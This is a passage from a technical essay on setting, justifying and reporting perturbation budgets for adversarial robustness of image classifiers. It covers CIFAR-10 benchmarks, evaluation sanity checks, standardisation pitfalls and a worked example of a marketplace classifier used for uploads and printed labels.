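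The LPIPS penalty depends on a similar assumption. The usual version of LPIPS couldn't separate label-preserving from label-changing perturbations, so the team computes the score with an averaged copy of the network being trained. They supported this choice by showing that LPIPS computed with a robust network separates two groups of attacked images. But they counted attacks on an ordinary network as label-preserving and attacks on a robust one as label-changing, regardless of how a person would label each image.

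The paper's accuracy figures also all use the original labels. A more direct test would be to show people the images at 16/255 and count how often the network agrees with their labels, as Tramèr and colleagues did for MNIST. This could show whether OA-AT follows human judgement more closely or only makes the network less confident.

### Low-contrast images change class sooner

Addepalli and colleagues suspect that an image's contrast largely determines how big a perturbation has to be to change its label. In their examples, attacks at the larger budgets leave high-contrast photographs recognizable but turn low-contrast ones into something else. This makes sense because a faint outline is easier to erase or redraw than a strong one.

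They measured each image's contrast as the variation in brightness among the 20% of pixels that deviate most from the average, then sorted the test images into ten contrast groups. OA-AT's advantage over AWP increased with contrast, which they take as evidence that OA-AT helps mostly with label-preserving attacks. That would follow if attacks on high-contrast images usually preserve the label, but the team judged this by eye.

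The link is a hypothesis, but it can still help in choosing a budget. A defender with limited money for a label test could start with the lowest-contrast images, which probably have the smallest label-change distance ε*(x). If people still label these correctly at the proposed budget, the other images are probably at less risk of a label change.

### A separate budget for each image

If the safe distance varies between images, training could use a different budget for each one. *Blind Adversarial Training* (Xie, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) argues that any uniform budget is too large for some images and pushes them past the boundary between classes. For each image, its method finds a small perturbation that just crosses the current network's boundary. It then caps the perturbations at their average length and multiplies them all by 0.9.

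Suppose three images lie 0.5, 1.0 and 2.1 from the boundary in ℓ2. The average distance is 1.2, so the third perturbation shrinks to 1.2. Multiplying by 0.9 then gives budgets of 0.45, 0.9 and 1.08. Capping perturbations at the average keeps a few extreme ones from dominating the training, and the factor of 0.9 is meant to keep perturbed images of different classes from overlapping.

Xie and colleagues report that the resulting networks are competitive over a range of attack sizes. They place the method between fixed budgets and approaches such as MMA training, which is designed to maximize each image's distance from the boundary. Friendly adversarial training, included in the table at the start of this section, has a similar effect because it stops an attack early once the network has misclassified the image a set number of times. At 16/255, its clean accuracy is ten points higher than that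 of standard adversarial training, and its accuracy under the largest attack is about four points lower.

The drawback is that these budgets depend on the distance to the network's boundary rather than on ε*(x). A clear photograph of a horse may lie very close to the boundary because the network classifies horses poorly. It would then get a small budget, even though people would still see a horse after a much larger change. The budgets also shift as the network learns, so they can't serve as a guarantee to anyone who relies on the classifier. A defender can train with them but still needs a separate budget, based on what people see, to test the classifier.

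### Progress since 2022

Robust accuracy at the usual CIFAR-10 budget has risen since Addepalli and colleagues published their method. In April 2026, Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 network still led the RobustBench leaderboard, with 73.71% robust accuracy. MeanSparse ranked second because stronger attacks reduced its robust accuracy from 75.28% under AutoAttack to 73.10%. The best entry from 2022 or earlier had 66.56% robust accuracy and 92.23% clean accuracy, and the larger OA-AT network was in 39th place.

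Much of the progress seems to come from more training data. The leading network trained on 300 million extra synthetic images. In 2023, a network close in size to the larger OA-AT network reached 92.44% clean and 67.31% robust accuracy with 20 million synthetic images, seven points above OA-AT on clean images and nine points above it under attack. Earlier robust training therefore lost some accuracy because it used too few examples. More examples may also help at 16/255, but they don't determine the correct label for a frog that looks like a deer.

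Training at even 8/255 lowers accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of RobustBench's networks with that of ordinarily trained ones. The 98 CIFAR-10 networks average 87.49%, which is 7.6 points below ordinary networks of the same or a related architecture. The ten most robust average 93.65%, still almost six points below the best ordinary network. Outside CIFAR-10, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) found that robust models consistently did slightly worse on clean test images when trained at 8/255 instead of 4/255.

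Recent work has often measured how networks fail at larger budgets. *SDM* (2026), which introduces a new attack, reports that an existing gradient attack succeeds against one defended CIFAR-10 network 57.28% of the time at 8/255, 92.93% at 16/255 and 99.60% at 24/255. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) tests its defence at six budgets up to 24/255 and reports a noticeable lead over earlier methods even at 24/255. That lead is hard to interpret because people misread many CIFAR-10 photographs when the perturbation is about that large, so part of it may come from the network keeping labels that no longer fit the images.

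Newer research also shows that training at one budget may not protect a network against smaller perturbations. *SORA* examines fast adversarial training, which computes each perturbation in one large step instead of many small ones. A network trained this way at 8/255 can score well against single-step perturbations of 6/255 but badly against those of 2/255, because it has learned to resist particular sizes. To address this, the paper varies the step size at random during training. Anyone who trains at a larger budget should therefore test the network at smaller ones too.

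RobustBench doesn't rank CIFAR-10 networks at 16/255, so a defender who needs that budget could start by testing the leading 8/255 networks at 16/255. Those networks were trained on extra data, which may make them more robust at 16/255 than networks trained for that budget in 2022, and they may lose less clean accuracy.

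## Testing the classifier and reporting the budget

A defender who tests one of the leading networks at 16/255 gets an accuracy figure, but other people can use it only if they know what it measures. A usable report states:

- the norm, or for a patch, the permitted area, positions and colours
- the pixel scale, 0–1 or 0–255, before any standardisation
- the budget ε, and whether it limits the change at the source or at the sensor
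- the criterion, invisibility or semantic consistency, and the people whose judgement it relies on
- the evidence for the criterion, such as a visibility or label test, or an admission that the value comes from earlier papers
- the attack, with its loss, step size, number of steps and number of restarts
- accuracy on clean images and over a range of budgets, not only at ε

Papers usually give no evidence for the criterion. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) knew of no published reasons for the customary budgets when they wrote *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*. They looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three conferences in 2019 and 2020, and 12 gave results for only one budget.

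Reporting a budget without its norm can hide most of a network's weakness. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tested 20 robust CIFAR-10 networks. One trained for ℓ∞ robustness scores 66.7% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 but only 7.8% at an ℓ1 budget of 12. One trained for ℓ1 robustness scores 35.7% and 51.7% at the same two budgets.

Carlini and colleagues prefer reporting a few different attacks, each tuned to the defence, over many similar ones. They also recommend counting an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. Suppose a classifier gets 100 clean images right, and two attacks each fool it on 30 of them, with 10 in common. Its accuracy is 70% under either attack alone, but its robust accuracy is 50%, because an attacker can use whichever attack works on each image. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) adds that papers often test attacks on different models,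 with different measures of success and amounts of computing, so their results are hard to compare.

Even a complete report is not enough to determine how much accuracy an application needs. Mahmood and colleagues give the example of an election where one candidate leads by two points and 12% of voters leave the race blank. The attacker prints a hidden mark for the trailing candidate on every ballot, and the machine mistakes only 10% of these marks for votes. On blank ballots, these mistakes add votes for the trailing candidate. On ballots for the leader, they look like double votes, and 30% of those voters submit the ballot anyway, which cancels their vote. The trailing candidate wins by about half a point, even though the classifier's robust accuracy is 90%.

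### Accuracy over a range of budgets

To draw an accuracy curve, a tester finds the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier on each image. If d(x) is its size, and d(x) = 0 for images that the classifier gets wrong without an attack, then the robust accuracy at budget ε is

ρ(ε) = (number of images with d(x) > ε) / (number of images)

For example, if five images have distances of 0, 3/255, 6/255, 10/255 and 20/255, accuracy is 60% at a budget of 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and 20% at 16/255.

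Minimum-norm attacks search for d(x) directly. Carlini and colleagues point out that a fixed-budget attack such as PGD can also find it by trying larger and smaller budgets on each image. Either search may miss the smallest perturbation, so further searching can only lower the measured curve. Scionis and colleagues use this to save time. In one comparison, a network's curve after 4,000 passes was already below another's after 12,000, so the weaker network needed no further testing.

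Comparing networks at a single point on the curve can lead a defender to choose the wrong one. Risse and colleagues compared small CIFAR-10 networks trained in different ways. At 1/255, the adversarially trained network has a robust accuracy of 62%, against 57% for one trained with a method called robust loss. The robust-loss network does better at larger budgets, with 43% against 32% at 4/255 and 27% against 8% at 8/255. The adversarially trained network is therefore the better choice for a defender whose visibility test gave a limit of 1/255, but not for one who needs 8/255.

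The ranking of the ballot classifiers also reverses as the budget grows. At 8/255 on screen, SimpleCNN's accuracy is 0.824 and the SVM's is 0.500. At 32/255, SimpleCNN's accuracy falls to 0, but the SVM's is 0.499 because the attack still doesn't make the SVM misclassify filled bubbles.

Risse and colleagues also noticed that MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks trained with a budget of 0.1 start to lose accuracy at a different rate when perturbations reach about that size. This could mean that training moved the boundary between classes just past 0.1 on many images and achieved little beyond it. A test at 0.1 alone would not show this change in rate.

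The rankings of newer networks also change with the budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five ranks. Some of these moves may reflect small differences in score, since six of the networks score between 64.2% and 67.3% at the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Swaps in rank above the usual budget seem rarer in ℓ∞, where the team found only one, on ImageNet.

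One proposal is to rank networks by the area under the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation size ε, relative to the best result that any network achieves on each image. This avoids choosing an ε, but I think a defender should choose one. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞ area extends well past 8/255, to sizes at which people no longer agree with many of the original labels. A network can therefore gain area by keeping labels that no longer fit. The area can also hide a large difference at the budget that matters. In ℓ2, one network trails another by about 11 points at 0.5 but has a slightly larger area. It is better to choose ε first, compare the curves up to that point, and use the rest of the curve to check the attack.

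### Checks that expose a false result

If an attack works, accuracy should fall or stay level as ε grows. With an unlimited budget, accuracy should reach zero, because the attacker can replace any image with one from another class. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against ε up to a budget large enough that accuracy falls to zero.

Mahmood and colleagues' first attacks failed this check. They attacked each ballot classifier with two losses: cross-entropy, the usual choice, and the difference between the network's two raw outputs. These are the results for two networks on blank and filled bubbles together:

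| Network and loss | 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, cross-entropy | 1.000 | 0.492 | 0 | 0.453 |
| VGG-16, output difference | 1.000 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet-20, cross-entropy | 0.304 | 0.647 | 0.645 | 0.644 |
| ResNet-20, output difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

VGG-16's measured accuracy of 0.453 at 255/255, where the attacker can change any pixel to any value, is wrong. The perturbations that fooled the network on every image at 64/255 are also allowed at 255/255, so its accuracy there must be 0. ResNet-20 is a more dangerous case, because someone who tested it only at 16/255 with cross-entropy would report an accuracy of 0.647 for a network that has no robustness.

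The cause was rounding. With cross-entropy, the attack gets its direction from the difference between the network's probabilities and the true label. For one marked image, ResNet-20's raw outputs were about 49.2 for "marked" and −48.6 for "blank", which makes the probability of "blank" about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so the computer rounded it to 0. The probabilities then matched the label exactly, so every gradient was 0 and the attack had no direction to follow. The second loss still works because it uses the difference between the raw outputs, which doesn't vanish when the network is confident.

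The team attributes VGG-16's odd result to the same gradient problem, although it counted zero gradients only in other models. None of these networks had a defence that might have hidden its gradients, so the problem can affect anyone who tests a very confident classifier.

Several other checks are cheap to run:

- At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, which allows an all-grey image, accuracy should be no better than guessing.
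- An attack with many steps should succeed at least as often as one with a single step.
- An attack that uses gradients should succeed more often than one that doesn't, and much more often than random noise.
- Doubling the number of steps should make almost no difference. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends a second curve for this, with accuracy plotted against the number of steps or queries.

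A printed attack can fail the first check for a different reason. After printing and scanning, ResNet-20's accuracy on blank bubbles rose from 0.962 at 16/255 to 0.996 at 32/255. The attack did not account for printing, so a larger change in the file was not necessarily more effective in the scan. A report should present such figures as accuracy against one attack that was not adapted to printing, not as robust accuracy.

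Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could pass every check on their list. The checks also can't reveal that a budget is too large, because they all score predictions against the original label. The curve should therefore mark the perturbation size at which people start to label the images differently.

### Budgets on standardised inputs

As the CIFAR-10 statistics showed, normalizing pixel values, also called standardising, changes the scale on which ε is measured. If μ is a colour channel's mean and σ its standard deviation, the perturbation δ becomes δ/σ:

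(x + δ − μ)/σ − (x − μ)/σ = δ/σ

If an attack works on standardised inputs, its budget is the raw-pixel budget divided by σ, the standard deviation used to standardise them. If σ is 0.247, a raw-pixel budget of 8/255, or 0.0314, becomes about 0.127.

Someone who forgets the division and enters 0.0314 tests a raw budget of only about 2/255, which can make a network look much more robust than it is. The adversarially trained network of Risse and colleagues scores 8% at 8/255, but with this mistake it would score between 32% (its result at 4/255) and 62% (its result at 1/255).

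The permitted pixel range must also be converted for standardised inputs. With a mean of 0.491, black becomes about −1.99 and white about 2.06, so clipping values to between 0 and 1 will ruin the image. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (Ma, 2026) handles both steps correctly for classifiers that read financial charts. It defines the budget on raw pixels, converts it for standardised inputs, and clips the result to the converted range.

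Ma tests budgets from 0.25/255 to 1/255, although an ordinary image file can't store a change smaller than 1/255. That limit doesn't matter here because Ma is running a stress test, not modeling a real attacker. But a tester reporting results for uploaded files should say whether they rounded the attacked images to whole pixel values before classifying them.

Colour channels usually have different standard deviations, so each needs its own converted budget. In ℓ2, no single converted budget is exact, because dividing by the standard deviations stretches some channels more than others. Making standardisation the first step inside the classifier is simpler, because the attack then works on raw pixels. The tester can then compare the saved images with the originals. At a budget of 8/255, no stored value should differ by more than 8.

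Pixel scales can differ even within one study. Mahmood and colleagues trained Twins on pixels from 0 to 255 and their convolutional networks on pixels from 0 to 1, so a budget of 8/255 of the pixel range is 8 for Twins and 0.0314 for VGG-16.

### One classifier in two deployments

Suppose an online marketplace has a classifier that sorts 32-by-32 colour pictures of goods into ten categories. It uses the classifier on pictures that sellers upload and in its warehouse, where a camera photographs the picture printed on each box. A dishonest seller wants the classifier to choose a category with lower fees. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

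The marketplace allows at most 2% of pictures altered within the budget to become unreadable or get a different label from people. It tests 500 altered pictures at each perturbation size, using several attacks, and records the results for the attacks that are worst for the budget, meaning the one moderators reject least often and the one that changes the most labels.

| ℓ∞ size | Moderators reject, on screen | New label or unreadable, on screen | New label or unreadable, on paper |
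|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 97% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 12/255 | 99% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 16/255 | 100% | 4% | 1% |
| 24/255 | 100% | 11% | 5% |

Every upload goes to a moderator like the one described earlier, who looks for signs of tampering but doesn't check the category, so the criterion is whether the moderator can see the perturbation. The test shows pictures one at a time, without the original for comparison, at the size the moderator normally sees, and with clean pictures mixed in.

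The classifier has to withstand the changes that moderators miss. The marketplace wants moderators to stop at least 95% of larger changes, which gives a limit of 8/255. With 500 pictures, the standard error of the moderators' 97% rate is about 0.8 points, so the true rate is probably above 95%. Only 0.4% of pictures lose their label at this size, well within the tolerated share. The classifier receives the uploaded file unchanged, so the budget needs no allowance for capture. It also needs no patch area, provided moderators reject pasted patches just as reliably.

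Warehouse staff see the printed pictures but have no reason to stop a box because of a smudge or a sticker. The criterion is therefore semantic consistency, meaning that a picture must still match its label, with no limit on how visible the perturbation is. In print, 1% of pictures no longer match their label at 16/255 (standard error about 0.4 points), compared with 5% at 24/255. The budget is 16/255, measured in the file sent to the printer.

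Training should add a change of up to 16/255 to the source file and then simulate printing, lighting, blur and noise. The warehouse lamps can multiply brightness by anything from 0.8 to 1.25, so a change of 16/255 may reach the camera as 20/255. The lamp brightens the picture along with the change, so people still see the same thing. Training on camera images with a plain budget of 20/255 would be a mistake, because that budget would also allow an attacker to change what people see in a dimly lit picture.

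A seller could also put a sticker on the printed picture, which is 60 mm wide. In a separate label test, stickers 8 mm square change the label of 1% of pictures, and larger stickers change the labels of too many. An 8 mm sticker covers 1.8% of the picture. If the seller turns the sticker by 45 degrees, it is 11.3 mm across, or about 6 pixels, and it can touch 8 pixels in each direction if it doesn't line up with the grid. A defence designed for upright square patches therefore has to handle a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, or 6.3% of the image, which is well over the 2.4% that certified defences usually cover for images of this size.

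The resulting specifications are:

| | Uploads with a moderator | Printed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Norm and scale | ℓ∞, raw pixels from 0 to 1 | ℓ∞, raw pixels from 0 to 1 |
| Budget | 8/255 in the uploaded file | 16/255 in the file sent to the printer |
| Criterion | Invisibility to the moderator | Semantic consistency |
| Evidence | Moderators reject 97% of 500 pictures at 8/255 | 1% of 500 printed pictures lose their label at 16/255 |
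| Capture | None | Printing, blur, noise, brightness from 0.8 to 1.25 times |
| Patch | None | One sticker up to 8 mm square, at any position and angle, in any colour |
| Attack | AutoAttack and an attack tuned to the classifier | Expectation over transformation, confirmed on real prints |
| Accuracy reported at | 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16/255, and with no limit | 0, 8, 16, 24 and 32/255, and with no limit |

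The second specification covers noise or a sticker, but not both at once. A sticker might change the label of a picture that noise has made harder to read, so the combination would need its own label test.

### If nobody looks at the uploads

If the marketplace stops checking uploads, the attack is still digital and the classifier still receives the same file, but the moderators' test results no longer matter. The criterion becomes semantic consistency, so the budget rises from 8/255 to 12/255, the largest tested size at which at least 98% of pictures still match their labels when viewed on screen.

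The seller can also make changes that a moderator would have rejected. The specification now needs a maximum patch area. The marketplace can set it by pasting squares of different sizes over the features that distinguish categories and asking people to label the results. The specification also needs limits on shifts, rotations and crops, which the ℓ∞ budget doesn't cover. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing rotations and shifts directly for any defence claimed to be generally robust.

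Training for this wider specification will probably reduce accuracy somewhat on honest sellers' pictures. The marketplace should weigh that loss against the moderators' wages, since moderation made the smaller budget possible.

Checking one upload in ten wouldn't justify going back to 8/255. Nine out of ten visible changes would still get through, and a seller whose picture is rejected can upload another. Spot checks could justify a smaller budget only if the penalty were severe enough to deter sellers. The original specification should name the moderator as an assumption, so that whoever cancels the checks knows the classifier needs a new budget.
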